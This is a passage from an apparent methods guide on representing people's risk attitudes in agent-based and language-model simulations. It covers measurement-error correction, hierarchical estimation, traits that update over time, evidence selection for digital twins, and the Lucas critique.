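| Evidence chosen for each task | A rule for which answers count, and when | A long survey, plus some people's answers to the task |

### Correcting a score for measurement error

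Someone with an extreme score probably owes part of it to random error. The best estimate of that person's lasting level is therefore closer to the average:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose a person scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on risk tolerance. If the score is a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61, the best estimate is about 0.9 standard deviations above average. If it comes from a typical task, with a reliability of 0.25, the best estimate is under 0.4. A modeller who enters the raw task score puts the agent four times as far from the average as the best estimate.

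The correction keeps people in the same order if they all answered the same questions, so it improves exact predictions but not rankings. It also makes the population too uniform. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.61, people's lasting trait levels have a standard deviation of √0.61 = 0.78, but the corrected scores have one of only 0.61. For a group forecast, the modeller can restore the missing spread by adding to each corrected score a random amount with a standard deviation of √(0.61 × 0.39) = 0.49. The agents then vary as much as people do, but each matches the person it represents slightly less well.

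### Hierarchical estimation

The formula above assumes that everyone's score is equally reliable and that the modeller knows the reliability. Hierarchical estimation needs neither assumption. It treats each person's trait as a draw from a population distribution and estimates that distribution together with the individual values. This pulls each individual value towards the group average, more strongly when the person's choices provide little information.

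Suppose risk aversion, r, has an average of 0.4 in the population and a standard deviation of 0.2. One person's choices, taken alone, suggest an r of 0.9. The weight on the person's own estimate is

0.2² / (0.2² + standard error²)

and the rest of the weight goes to the group average. The standard errors in the table are invented.

| Choices observed | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Combined estimate |
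|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 144 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Information about the population also helps when several combinations of parameters fit a person's choices almost equally well, because the method then favours the combination that is most common among other people. Murphy and ten Brincke found that this gave more reliable individual estimates of prospect theory's parameters than other common methods did.

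Scheibehenne and Pachur tested whether hierarchical estimates also predict people's lottery choices a week later better than separate fits for each person. The table shows the deviance, which is lower for better predictions.

| Model | Separate fits | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 149 | 141 |
| Rival model | 149 | 146 |

The models assigned nearly the same average probability to people's actual choices under both methods. Deviance gives a different result because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. It rises by 9.2 when a person makes a choice to which the model assigned a probability of 1%, and by 4.6 when that probability was 10%. The hierarchical estimates produced fewer extreme probabilities, so with 138 choices per person, hierarchical estimation mainly prevented overconfidence. It raised the average probability only when the researchers kept about a tenth of the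 choices.

Hierarchical estimation can also pull the estimates for people who really are unusual too close to the group average. In the rival model, some people chose very consistently in both weeks. Consistency had a test–retest correlation of 0.74 when it was estimated separately for each person, but only 0.29 when it was estimated hierarchically. A modeller who cares most about extreme people, such as the boldest investors in a market, should check that hierarchical estimation has not made them look too much like everyone else.

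Research on shopping shows the same dependence on the amount of data. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) used a survey in which each person chose from 16 menus of digital cameras, and predicted the last four choices from earlier ones. Fitting each person separately gave poor predictions when there were only a few choices per person. Of the three methods tested, the one that learned the population distribution from the data predicted best once it had nine or more choices per person.

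### Drawing the trait at random

A modeller who is unsure of a person's trait can draw one value at the start of each run and repeat the simulation many times, while one who thinks the person's attitude varies from day to day can draw a new value at every decision. The two designs can produce the same average behaviour but very different sequences of choices. Suppose an agent's risk aversion, r, has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent chooses ten times between a certain $30 and a 50% chance of $100. It gambles whenever r is below 0.42.

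| Design | Average number of gambles | What happens in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per run | 5.8 | All ten (58% of runs) or none (42%) |
| New draw at each decision | 5.8 | Usually between four and eight |

Whether risk tolerance is held fixed or varies over time has little effect on how many people in a large group gamble on a given day, but it greatly affects how many gamble every time and so risk repeated losses.

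Scheibehenne and Pachur represented uncertainty about each person's parameters by averaging predictions from 4,000 sets of values that were plausible given that person's choices in the first week. A modeller who instead draws new values at each decision needs to know how much one person's attitude varies. The difference between two survey answers is a poor guide because it also includes answering errors. An agent that treats the whole difference as real variation will behave too erratically.

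Independent draws also cancel out across a population. Among 1,000 agents like the one above, the share that gambles would stay within a few points of 58% every day. But real people's moods can shift together. If a crash raised everyone's r by 0.1, the share would fall to 21%, and independent variation of any size would not produce that drop.

### Traits that respond to events

To represent a shared reaction, the modeller can make the trait depend on a state:

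r today = usual r + b × state

The state might be the size of yesterday's fall in prices, and b is how strongly people react to it. The epidemic model by Manrubia and Zanette, in which people took fewer risks as infections rose, works this way. The trait can also have different values for different areas of life, such as money and health. This captures stable if–then patterns, but each value is estimated from fewer survey questions. As a compromise, hierarchical estimation can pull a person's value for health towards their general level when the survey has few questions about health.

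Changes that last for years need an updating rule. The model that Salamanca fitted to the Dutch survey can serve as one. Leaving out the effects of characteristics such as age and income, it is

new trait = average + 0.966 × (old trait − average) + random change

The random change has a standard deviation of about 0.22 a year, in units of the survey scores. The table shows an agent whose true risk aversion starts one unit above average.

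| Years later | Expected risk aversion | Standard deviation around it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The population's spread stays about the same, because the pull towards the average offsets the random changes.

This rule needs two more parameters than a fixed trait does, one for persistence and one for the size of the random changes. Each kind of event that affects the trait adds at least one more, and another if the effect fades. Salamanca's method also needs at least three waves of data.

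Even a long survey may not give a precise estimate of how much people's risk aversion changes from year to year. Salamanca repeated the analysis on 13 subsamples of people who had answered for three to 15 years in a row. The estimated variance of the yearly changes ranged from 0 to 0.187, compared with 0.048 in the main analysis. At the top of that range, people change about twice as much each year as the main estimate implies. A modeller should therefore run the simulation with several values of this variance.

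The updating rule is more useful for groups than for individuals. Salamanca found that characteristics such as income, wealth and occupation helped predict how risk averse people were, but together did not detectably predict whose risk aversion would change. Random changes can make a simulated population evolve realistically, but they cannot predict which members will become less risk averse. For one person, the best forecast is the expected value in the table.

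The effects of events on traits are the least certain part. In the pandemic study by Adema and colleagues, even the direction of the effect depended on the measure used.

### Choosing the evidence for each task

A modeller can also keep a person's recorded answers fixed and vary which ones the agent uses. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tried this in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, using digital twins of people from the Twin-2K-500 survey. Each twin predicted whether the person would buy products at the prices shown.

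A language model read some of the shopping questions, without the answers, and proposed six attributes that might matter. It then found each person's relevant answers elsewhere in the survey. Deng and colleagues kept an attribute only if adding those answers improved predictions for a training group of 20 people and 20 products. Two attributes passed: restraint in spending, measured by four survey questions, and a preference for distinctive brands, measured by three.

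The twins received these seven answers and a rule for when to use them. Under this rule, restraint makes a purchase less likely, especially of something that is not a necessity, and the preference for distinctive brands counts only when the brand is clearly mainstream or distinctive. One person gave mixed answers about spending but strongly avoided mainstream brands. The twin with the full survey predicted that this person would buy a mainstream brand of chicken wings for $12.98, while the twin with the rule correctly predicted a refusal.

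Deng and colleagues then tested the twins, which ran on GPT-5.4-nano, on 20 new products and 30 new people who had answered the same questions in two survey waves.

| | Correct, first wave | Correct, second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with the full survey | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Twin with seven answers and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |

People repeated their own answer 85.0% of the time, so the new twins closed about a fifth of the gap. When the researchers replaced the two attributes with two that had failed the training test, accuracy fell back to 57.1% and 55.8%, so the gain came from choosing the right evidence, not just from shortening the prompt. Three other models were given the full survey and scored between 58.6% and 60.8%, which was not detectably different from the small model's score with seven answers.

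It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the individual. Deng and colleagues also trained a simple decision tree on the training group's purchase decisions, using the two attributes and facts about the products. In the second wave, the tree was right 68.5% of the time with each person's own attribute scores and 65.2% of the time with other people's scores. Even with other people's scores, it was right more often than the twin with the correct person's answers. Using the right person's scores therefore added only about three percentage points to the tree's accuracy. Deng and colleagues don't report testing the twins with other people's information.

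The method also failed outside shopping. Deng and colleagues tried nine attributes, including ones about lotteries and small risks, on questions about cognitive biases. None detectably improved the predictions, though each test covered at most 20 people. Choosing evidence for each task is a promising way to use a long survey, but it has not yet worked for decisions about risk.

### When a fixed trait is the better choice

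Over a short period, measurement error matters more than real change. In Salamanca's data, the error in a single risk-aversion score has a standard deviation of about 0.54, while a typical year's random change is 0.22. For a simulation of a year or less, measuring each person a second time would therefore help more than adding a rule that updates their score over time.

A fixed trait also makes it easier to compare policies on the same population. Suppose a modeller simulates 100 agents with and without a policy that makes 5% more of them gamble. If each run has a new set of agents, the share who gamble will typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance, enough to hide the policy's effect. Using the same agents with the same traits in both runs removes those chance differences.

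These advantages shrink as the simulation gets longer. After ten years, an agent with a fixed trait is noticeably too extreme on average, and it cannot show how a crash or an illness changed anyone. Persona drift in a language-model agent cannot replace a rule for updating the trait, because the drift is caused by the length of the conversation rather than by events in the simulated person's life.

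### Policies that change behaviour

A policy can change behaviour that a modeller has assumed is constant. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that for this reason economists could not use the leading models of the time to compare policies, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. The models' equations described past behaviour, such as how much households spend when their income rises. But households base their spending partly on what they expect to earn, and a new policy changes those expectations, so equations fitted under the old policy may stop working.

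In one of Lucas's examples, people spend according to their long-run income. They have learned that many changes in income are temporary, so they usually adjust their spending slowly. Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year, and people believe it. With plausible numbers in Lucas's formulas, they spend $900 more at once, while the equation fitted to their past behaviour predicts an increase of about $300 in the first year and $760 in the fifth.

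Another example is a tax credit for companies that invest. Earlier estimates assumed that companies would regard the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if it typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five, introducing it would increase companies' demand for equipment by about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied, because companies would hurry to buy before it ended.

Forecasters in the 1970s kept adjusting their equations to recent data, which helped them predict the next few months. But Lucas pointed out that these adjustments followed changes in behaviour without explaining how a new policy would cause them. Similarly, the updating rule for risk aversion reproduces the changes that Dutch households went through, but it cannot show how a new pension system would affect their attitudes to risk.

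The usual reply is to hold fixed something deeper than behaviour, such as tastes, and calculate behaviour from it. Lucas also expected a parameter that reflects tastes and technology to be fairly stable. Risk aversion is an obvious candidate. An agent with risk aversion of r = 0.5 prefers a certain $30 to a 50% chance of $100. Suppose the government then guarantees $10 to anyone who loses the gamble. A modeller who recorded the trait as "takes the safe option" will predict no change, but one who recorded r = 0.5 can calculate that the gamble is now worth about $43 to the agent, so the agent will take it.

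*Are Deep Parameters Stable?* points out that economists had made relatively little effort to test whether deep parameters stay constant. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007) estimated a model of the American economy whose parameters could drift, and found strong evidence that they did. The parameters for how firms and households set prices moved with inflation, so they were probably not deep. These results provide little direct evidence about risk aversion, but Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had lived through poor stock returns were less willing to take financial risks, which suggests that r can change too. A model with a fixed r may therefore predict how people first respond to a policy but miss how years of living under it change them.

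The critique also applies to language-model agents. A profile that mentions a habit, such as keeping all savings in the bank, describes behaviour under the current rules. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates tax policy with agents of this kind, who vote periodically on who sets the taxes. It presents this as a way to reduce the problem, because the rules evolve with the economy. However, evolving rules do not show that the agents react to policy as people would. Buchanan and Foster found that a model's choices can depend on irrelevant details in how the options are presented, so an agent might respond to the wording of a policy as well as its content.

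*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) reports the most relevant test of such agents. Manning and Horton gave agents instructions based on theories of behaviour and built them using human data from a few games. They then used the agents to predict how people would first play 1,500 new games, drawn at random from 883,320. On average, these agents predicted people's choices better than game theory's standard solutions, an established behavioural model and agents without the special instructions. So a description of how people decide can still predict their behaviour under new rules, at least their first reactions. A modeller could test a simulated population on a past reform in the same way, by building the agents from data collected before the reform and predicting what people did in the years after.
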